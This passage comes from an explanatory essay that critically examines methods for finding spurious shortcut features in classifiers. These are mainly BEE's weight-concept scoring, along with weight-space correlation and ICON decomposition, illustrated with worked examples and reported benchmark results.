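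A random sample is enough to find a common cue. Ten random horse photographs will include at least one tag 89% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing a cue with a prevalence of 1%, an analyst would need to look at 299 heatmaps per class, or about 300,000 for all of ImageNet, and would then have to notice the roughly three odd ones in each class. Neuhaus and colleagues show a person only 50 training images per class, but they select them from the whole class, five for each of ten components. If one of those components responded to marching bands, all five of its images could show one, even though only 13 images in the class do.

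## Firefighters and fire trucks: reading a classifier's weights

A trained classifier's weights are the same for every image, so an analyst can read them without picking an input that contains the cue. BEE, the method of Păduraru and colleagues, compares these weights with words. It began as ConceptDrift. *WASP* (Păduraru, Bărbălau and colleagues, 2024) presented a second version, and the BEE paper came out in 2026.

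### How BEE works

BEE starts with a linear probe on CLIP's image embeddings. It sets the initial weights of each class to CLIP's text embedding of the class name, so the untrained probe classifies images by comparing them with the class names. Păduraru and colleagues then train the probe on the labelled images. The weights for "fire truck" move away from the text embedding of "fire truck" and towards whatever helps the probe pick out fire trucks in this dataset.

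BEE also needs a list of concepts. A captioning model describes each image, and a keyword extractor keeps the top 256 phrases at each of two length settings, three words and five. Two filters then remove words for the classes. The first, a language model, shortens "bird in a bamboo forest" to "bamboo forest". The second deletes any broader or narrower term for a class, using WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words from general to specific. For ImageNet, Păduraru and colleagues used only the WordNet filter. Filtering left 294 concepts for Waterbirds and 368,170 for ImageNet.

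BEE then scores each concept for each class:

score(c, k) = w_k · c − min_j (w_j · c)

where c is the concept's text embedding, w_k is the trained weights of class k, and the last term is the concept's match with whichever class it matches least. To decide how many concepts to keep, BEE sorts the scores for a class, smooths the curve and draws a straight line from its highest point to its lowest. It cuts the list where the curve lies furthest below the line, which is roughly where a steep drop becomes a long flat tail.

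### How much each image counts

The trained weights also combine all the images in a class, so it isn't obvious that they avoid the dilution that affects SpLiCE and Lg. The training settings make it possible to work this out. The probe minimises cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. If p(x) is the probability of "fire truck" that the probe gives an image with embedding x, a step of gradient descent changes the fire truck weights by a multiple of

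Σ (1 − p(x)) x over fire trucks − Σ p(x) x over all other images

Each image moves the probe's weights towards its embedding if it shows a fire truck and away from it otherwise, in proportion to the probe's error on that image. Hard images therefore have the most influence, as they did in Mulchandani and Kim's experiments.

In the invented dataset, 13 of the 1,300 fire truck pictures include a marching band. Suppose the band hides most of the truck in those 13 pictures, so the probe's error on them is 0.6. The errors below are also invented.

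| Images | Number | Error on each | Total pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire trucks with a marching band | 13 | 0.6 | 7.8 |
| Fire trucks with a street | 650 | 0.01 | 6.5 |
| Other classes with a street | 64,350 | 0.0001 | −6.4 |

The 13 images with a band have a slightly larger effect on the classifier's weights than the 650 with a street. Street scenes in other classes also cancel nearly all of the street's effect, but no other class contains a band, so the band's effect isn't canceled.

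If the remaining 1,287 fire trucks all have an error of 0.01, the 13 band images supply 38% of the class's total pull, although they are 1% of its images. Suppose, as in the earlier example for Lg, that a band raises an image's similarity to the text "marching band" by 0.1. The error-weighted average then rises by 0.038, while the plain average rises by 0.001. If every image had the same error, the two averages would be equal, and reading the weights would have no advantage over taking the plain average.

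### When a rare concept leaves no trace

If the truck is clearly visible behind the band, the error on those 13 images may also be 0.01. Their total pull is then 0.13, a fiftieth of the pull of the 650 street scenes. BEE's starting point makes such a small error more likely, because many images are easy for the probe before training begins. The probe multiplies each similarity by 100 before the softmax, so if an image is just 0.05 closer to its own class name than to its only serious rival, the odds are already about 148 to 1 and the error is 0.7%.

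In that case BEE would be right to leave the band out, because the probe has hardly learned it. But a developer may be using a different classifier, such as a network trained from scratch on the same images. That network could have learned the band, as some of Yang and colleagues' networks learned a pattern from three images, and the weights of a CLIP probe would not show this.

Even hard images may not leave a clear trace of the band, because each one pulls the weights towards everything it shows. If the 13 trucks are small and far away, the weights also move towards crowds and distant vehicles. Once any of these features makes the images easy to classify, the errors shrink and the pull weakens. Păduraru and colleagues also rescale each class's weights to length 1 after every update and use validation accuracy, which a cue in 13 images would barely affect, to decide when to stop training.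 Their optimiser, AdamW, adjusts the size of each step, so the totals above compare how strongly the images pull on the weights but do not predict how far the weights move.

### What a high score means

In its blog post, bit-ml calls a concept suspicious if it is "uniquely aligned" with one class. The post gives a different formula, which subtracts the concept's best match among the other classes, so a concept can have a positive score in at most one class. The other formula subtracts the worst match, so a concept can score highly in every class it resembles. The two formulas give the same positive scores when there are two classes, but can rank concepts very differently when there are 1,000.

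The published ImageNet lists must come from the second formula, because "crochet squares" has a positive score for both "crossword" (0.283) and "doormat" (0.315). A high score therefore doesn't mean a concept is specific to one class, and it has no simple relation to purity.

The score also uses the final weights rather than how much they changed during training. The top concepts for "coffeemaker" include "kettle" and "thermos", and those for "eraser" include "crayons" and "chalk". CLIP probably placed these words near the class names before the probe's training began. Subtracting each concept's match with the initial weights would help separate what the probe learned from what was already there.

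Some of the listed concepts are not spurious in the sense used here. The list for "bald eagle" includes "osprey", a similar-looking bird, along with the more convincing "row of american flags". The list for coffeemakers includes vases, and several phrases in the list for erasers contain "band aid", although vases and Band-Aids are themselves ImageNet classes. Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that their filters could let class words through, but say they did not see this happen at scale. The WordNet filter can also remove too much. Taken literally, its rule would delete "flower", because ImageNet has a class for daisies, and BEE would then miss the flowers that B2T linked to errors on ants.

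### Peafowl with firefighters

The highest-scoring concepts for "fire truck" were "firefighter spraying", "group of firefighters" and "firefighters". To check whether such concepts affect predictions, Păduraru and colleagues used the image generator FLUX.1-dev to make 1,000 pictures for each of several prompts. Some prompts described an animal from ImageNet, and others described the same animal with a concept that BEE had linked to a different class. The researchers checked by hand that the pictures matched the prompts.

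| Animal | Added to the picture | Correct without it | Correct with it | Linked class predicted with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | firefighters | 100.0% | 5.3% | fire truck, 93.4% |
| Mexican hairless dog | man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | crossword, 36.6% |
| Bernese mountain dog | shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | American lobster, 37.2% |

Without the added concept, the classifier never predicted the linked class. The peafowl result is very strong evidence that the classifier uses firefighters as a cue for fire trucks, because almost all the errors were of the predicted kind.

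The other two results are less clear. The classifier assigned 62.5% of the pictures with a newspaper, and 52.2% of those with shrimp and pasta, to some third class. The newspaper prompt also put the dog in a man's lap in a chair, which probably made the dog smaller in the picture, and the classifier recognised fewer than half of these dogs even when they were pictured alone. ImageNet has a class for carbonara, so the classifier may have labelled some of the Bernese mountain dog pictures as the pasta. Control pictures with an unrelated object would show how much of the fall in accuracy comes from adding any object at all.

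These tests also compare pictures with and without the concept, not the probe before and after training. They show that the trained probe relies on firefighters, but CLIP may already have associated firefighters with fire trucks before the probe was trained on ImageNet.

Păduraru and colleagues repeated the peafowl test with 40 pictures from ChatGPT-4o, half with a firefighter and half without. Accuracy was 100% without a firefighter and 50% with one, and every wrong answer was "fire truck". They conclude that the result doesn't depend on the generator. This holds for the kind of error but not for how often it occurs, since 10 correct answers out of 20 would be extremely unlikely if the true accuracy were 5.3%. The effect may be smaller because the peafowl took up a large part of these pictures and there was only one firefighter in each. They also report the same pattern in real photographs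 from a news search, but don't say how many they used.

### Other classifiers on the same pictures

Păduraru and colleagues then ran many published ImageNet classifiers on the generated pictures. The table shows the accuracy of a few of these classifiers on each animal alone and with the added concept.

| Classifier | Peafowl | Peafowl with firefighters | Bernese mountain dog | Dog with shrimp and pasta |
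|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with BEE's probe | 100.0% | 5.3% | 99.8% | 10.6% |
| AlexNet | 100.0% | 4.6% | 96.2% | 23.3% |
| ResNet-50, first weights | 100.0% | 30.1% | 73.9% | 54.5% |
| ResNet-50, second weights | 100.0% | 80.1% | 99.7% | 88.4% |
| ViT-L/16 | 100.0% | 55.9% | 95.3% | 76.0% |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 100.0% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| ViT-H/14, linear classifier | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.1% |

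Nine of the classifiers still got at least 98% of the peafowl with firefighters right, so some strong models were hardly affected, although Păduraru and colleagues emphasise the large drops and describe the impact on state-of-the-art models as major. They report only accuracy for these other classifiers, so we don't know how many of the errors were "fire truck".

The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture and training data, ImageNet, but different training recipes. Counting firefighters in the training images would give the same number for both, but their accuracy with firefighters differs by 50 percentage points.

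This variation limits what BEE can reveal about other models. The ViT-H/14 in the last row was almost unaffected. Like BEE's probe, it uses a linear classifier on frozen embeddings, but the embeddings come from a different network. A list of concepts from a CLIP probe therefore suggests what to test in another classifier, but those tests still have to be run. The BEE paper's abstract reports that the spurious features persist after full fine-tuning, which changes the whole network rather than only the last layer, and that they transfer across models, though the table shows that this transfer can be uneven.

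### Online comments and chest X-ray notes

BEE can also analyse text, using a text embedding model instead of CLIP. Păduraru and colleagues applied it to CivilComments, a collection of online comments that they divided into offensive and non-offensive. The top concepts for "offensive" were "hypocrisy", "troll", "silly" and "hate". Some of these are arguably part of what makes a comment offensive, so a person would still have to decide which are spurious.

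Păduraru and colleagues also tested BEE on the notes that accompany chest X-rays in MIMIC-CXR, a collection of medical records. They report that BEE found clinical shortcuts that led to dangerous false negatives, in which a classifier misses a condition the patient has. This may be the most serious kind of error in their paper, because a doctor could act on it. Since the notes are text, an analyst could also run Gardner and colleagues' z-test on them to see whether word counts reveal the same shortcuts.

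### Comparison with SpLiCE, Lg and B2T

Păduraru and colleagues compare BEE with methods that average concept scores (SpLiCE and Lg) or describe a model's errors (B2T). They put each method's concepts into CLIP's prompts. If a method finds "forest", for example, the prompts include "a photo of a waterbird in the forest" and "a photo of a landbird in the forest". CLIP then uses these prompts to classify the images without further training.

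| Concepts in the prompts | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 84.2% | 72.8% | 87.7% |
| B2T | 48.1% | 86.1% | 72.8% | 88.0% |
| SpLiCE | 48.1% | 82.5% | 67.2% | 90.2% |
| Lg | 46.1% | 85.9% | 50.6% | 87.2% |
| BEE | 50.3% | 86.3% | 73.1% | 85.7% |

BEE has the best worst-group accuracy on both datasets, but it leads B2T by only 2.2 percentage points on Waterbirds and 0.3 on CelebA. Changing BEE's settings affects its accuracy by more than that. When Păduraru and colleagues used the top 30 concepts instead of the automatic cut-off, its accuracy on Waterbirds was 46.3%, below both SpLiCE and B2T. With GPT-3.5 as the language-model filter, it was 49.5%. SpLiCE reached 48.1% with only four words, "bamboo", "perched", "rainforest" and "flying".

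Lg's poor result on CelebA probably comes mostly from its keywords rather than from missing a concept. The keywords for the blond class included "blonde hair" itself, which makes a confusing prompt when combined with "non-blonde hair". BEE uses filters to remove such words.

On CivilComments, BEE's concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 33.1% to 53.2%, while average accuracy fell from 80.2% to 71.0%. There are no figures for the other three methods on this dataset.

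### Training without counterexamples

A second comparison gives BEE a clearer advantage. Păduraru and colleagues removed every counterexample from the training data, so that all the waterbirds were on water and all the landbirds on land. They then trained linear probes with a penalty on the spurious concepts that each method had found. For a concept c, the penalty is proportional to the average over classes of

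(w_k · c − average of w_j · c over all classes j)²

This pushes the weights of every class to match the concept equally well, so that the concept's presence no longer favours any one class. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Concepts in the penalty | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 43.2% ± 5.7 | 9.6% ± 1.0 | 18.6% ± 0.3 |
| Random class-neutral concepts | 46.6% ± 2.7 | 9.4% ± 0.0 | 19.1% ± 1.6 |
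| Lg | 50.4% ± 0.1 | 8.3% ± 0.0 | not tested |
| BEE | 57.9% ± 0.3 | 10.4% ± 0.5 | 31.3% ± 0.7 |

BEE's 7.5-point lead over Lg on Waterbirds and its lead over random concepts on CivilComments are both much larger than the variation between runs. On CelebA, BEE improves on no penalty by 0.8 points, which is within the variation, and every version still fails on about nine in ten images in the worst group. The method that Sagawa and colleagues introduced with Waterbirds did no better than ordinary training on any of the three datasets, because it gives more weight to groups that are no longer in the training data.

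This is good evidence that BEE can find useful concepts without the counterexamples that B2T needs. The reason BEE did better than Lg is less clear. Zhao and colleagues kept five keywords per class for Waterbirds, while BEE's published lists for the full dataset contain 22 phrases for landbirds and 21 for waterbirds. A longer list covers more ways of describing a forest or a lake, which alone might make the penalty more effective.

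The experiment also doesn't test rare cues, because removing the counterexamples gives the background a prevalence of 100%. Lg found the background too, with keywords such as "forest" and "lake" on the full dataset.

### Whether any of the concepts were rare

The paper's main example is unlikely to be a rare concept, since Păduraru and colleagues write that firefighters frequently appear with fire trucks. A class average would probably rank firefighters near the top, as SpLiCE did with purple flowers for monarch butterflies. The paper's criticism of averaging may be correct, but its results don't test it, because no experiment varies how often a concept occurs or runs SpLiCE or Lg on ImageNet, where rare concepts would be easiest to find.

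Some of the lower-ranked concepts could be rare. For fire trucks, BEE also listed "dashboard with flames" and "flames painted", and for waterbirds it listed "lifeguard", above "pond". Few bird photographs are likely to include a lifeguard. But Păduraru and colleagues do not report how many images contain these concepts or whether adding them changes a prediction. "Lifeguard" may score highly only because its text embedding is close to that of "water", which the probe certainly learned. A concept that isn't in the training images could score highly for the same reason, if someone added it to the list.

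BEE can also lose a rare concept before it computes any scores. Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that captioning models leave out details, which limits the concepts BEE can find. The keyword extractor then keeps only the top phrases. If "marching band" appears in the captions of only three of the 13 pictures, the extractor may drop it. BEE scores every concept for every class, which gives it an advantage here over methods that make a separate list for each class. In the real ImageNet, captions of trombone pictures could put "marching band" on the list even if no caption of a fire truck mentioned one.

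Păduraru and colleagues note that pixel-level details can disappear from CLIP's embeddings, and a probe can't learn a cue that the embeddings don't contain. The kind of fixed noise that Yang and colleagues added to images might be lost this way.

### Information that a model contains but does not use

*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (Wong, Pegios and colleagues, 2026) compares weights for a related purpose in medical imaging. An ultrasound image can reveal which scanner produced it, and a network's embeddings often contain that information. The paper examines whether a classifier also uses it.

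They trained networks to recognise four standard views of a fetus: head, abdomen, femur and thorax. They then froze each network and trained a second linear layer to identify the scanner from the same embeddings. They projected the weights for each view and each scanner onto the directions that account for 99% of the variation in the embeddings, keeping at least 50 directions, because a difference in a direction where the embeddings hardly vary has little effect. Finally, they computed the cosine similarity between each view's weights and each scanner's weights.

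The second layer identified the scanner correctly in 76.8% of the images, so information about the scanner was available to the classifier. But the weights for views and scanners were almost at right angles, which suggests that the classifier did not rely on that information. The weights were still almost at right angles when Wong and colleagues trained a network to predict the view, the scanner and other details together, although its accuracy on the scanner rose to 96.9%.

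They then trained networks on two smaller datasets. In the balanced one, each scanner produced 300 images of each view. In the biased one, most images of each view came from one scanner; for example, 700 of the 1,000 femur images did. The similarity between views and scanners stayed close to zero with the balanced data and rose with the biased data, especially in the networks trained on both tasks. The networks recognised the views about as accurately in both cases, so ordinary testing would not have exposed the difference.

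Wong and colleagues call high similarity a reliable indicator of shortcut learning, but note that it doesn't show the direction of the shortcut. The layer that identifies scanners learned from the same biased images, so it may have used the anatomy to predict the scanner. The two sets of weights would then be similar even if the view classifier didn't use the scanner. Comparing the view classifier's accuracy on femurs from the usual scanner and from the others would be a more direct test.

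In a model that predicts premature birth, the method found a moderate similarity with cervix length, which is medically relevant, and a weak one with the scanner. It also found a strong similarity with birth weight, but Wong and colleagues dismiss this result because their second layer could barely predict birth weight. A layer trained to detect something that appears in only 13 images would probably have the same problem. BEE avoids it by taking each concept's direction from CLIP's text embeddings, so it doesn't need labelled examples of a marching band.

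Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) show in *ICON decomposition* that correlations in the analyst's data can easily mislead a probe. They trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions, then examined it with a set of photographs in which they had added an artificial microscope lens, mostly to images of melanoma. The training photographs did not contain this lens, so the classifier could not have learned to use it. Yet as the correlation between the lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, a linear probe gave the lens increasing importance, up to 12% of the total across all concepts and classes.

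Their own method, ICON, measures how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains, considering all the concepts and the class together. Where two overlap, it attributes the shared part to the stronger. It attributed less than 1% of the variation in the classifier's last two layers to the lens. In classifiers trained with the lens in up to 90% of melanomas, the lens's share of the variation in the output rose to 43%. The lowest nonzero rate they used was 10% of melanomas, so they did not test ICON on rare cues.

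BEE's concept directions come from text, so correlations in the analyst's data cannot change them. But BEE scores "lifeguard" and "water" separately and, unlike ICON, has no step for dividing the credit between them.
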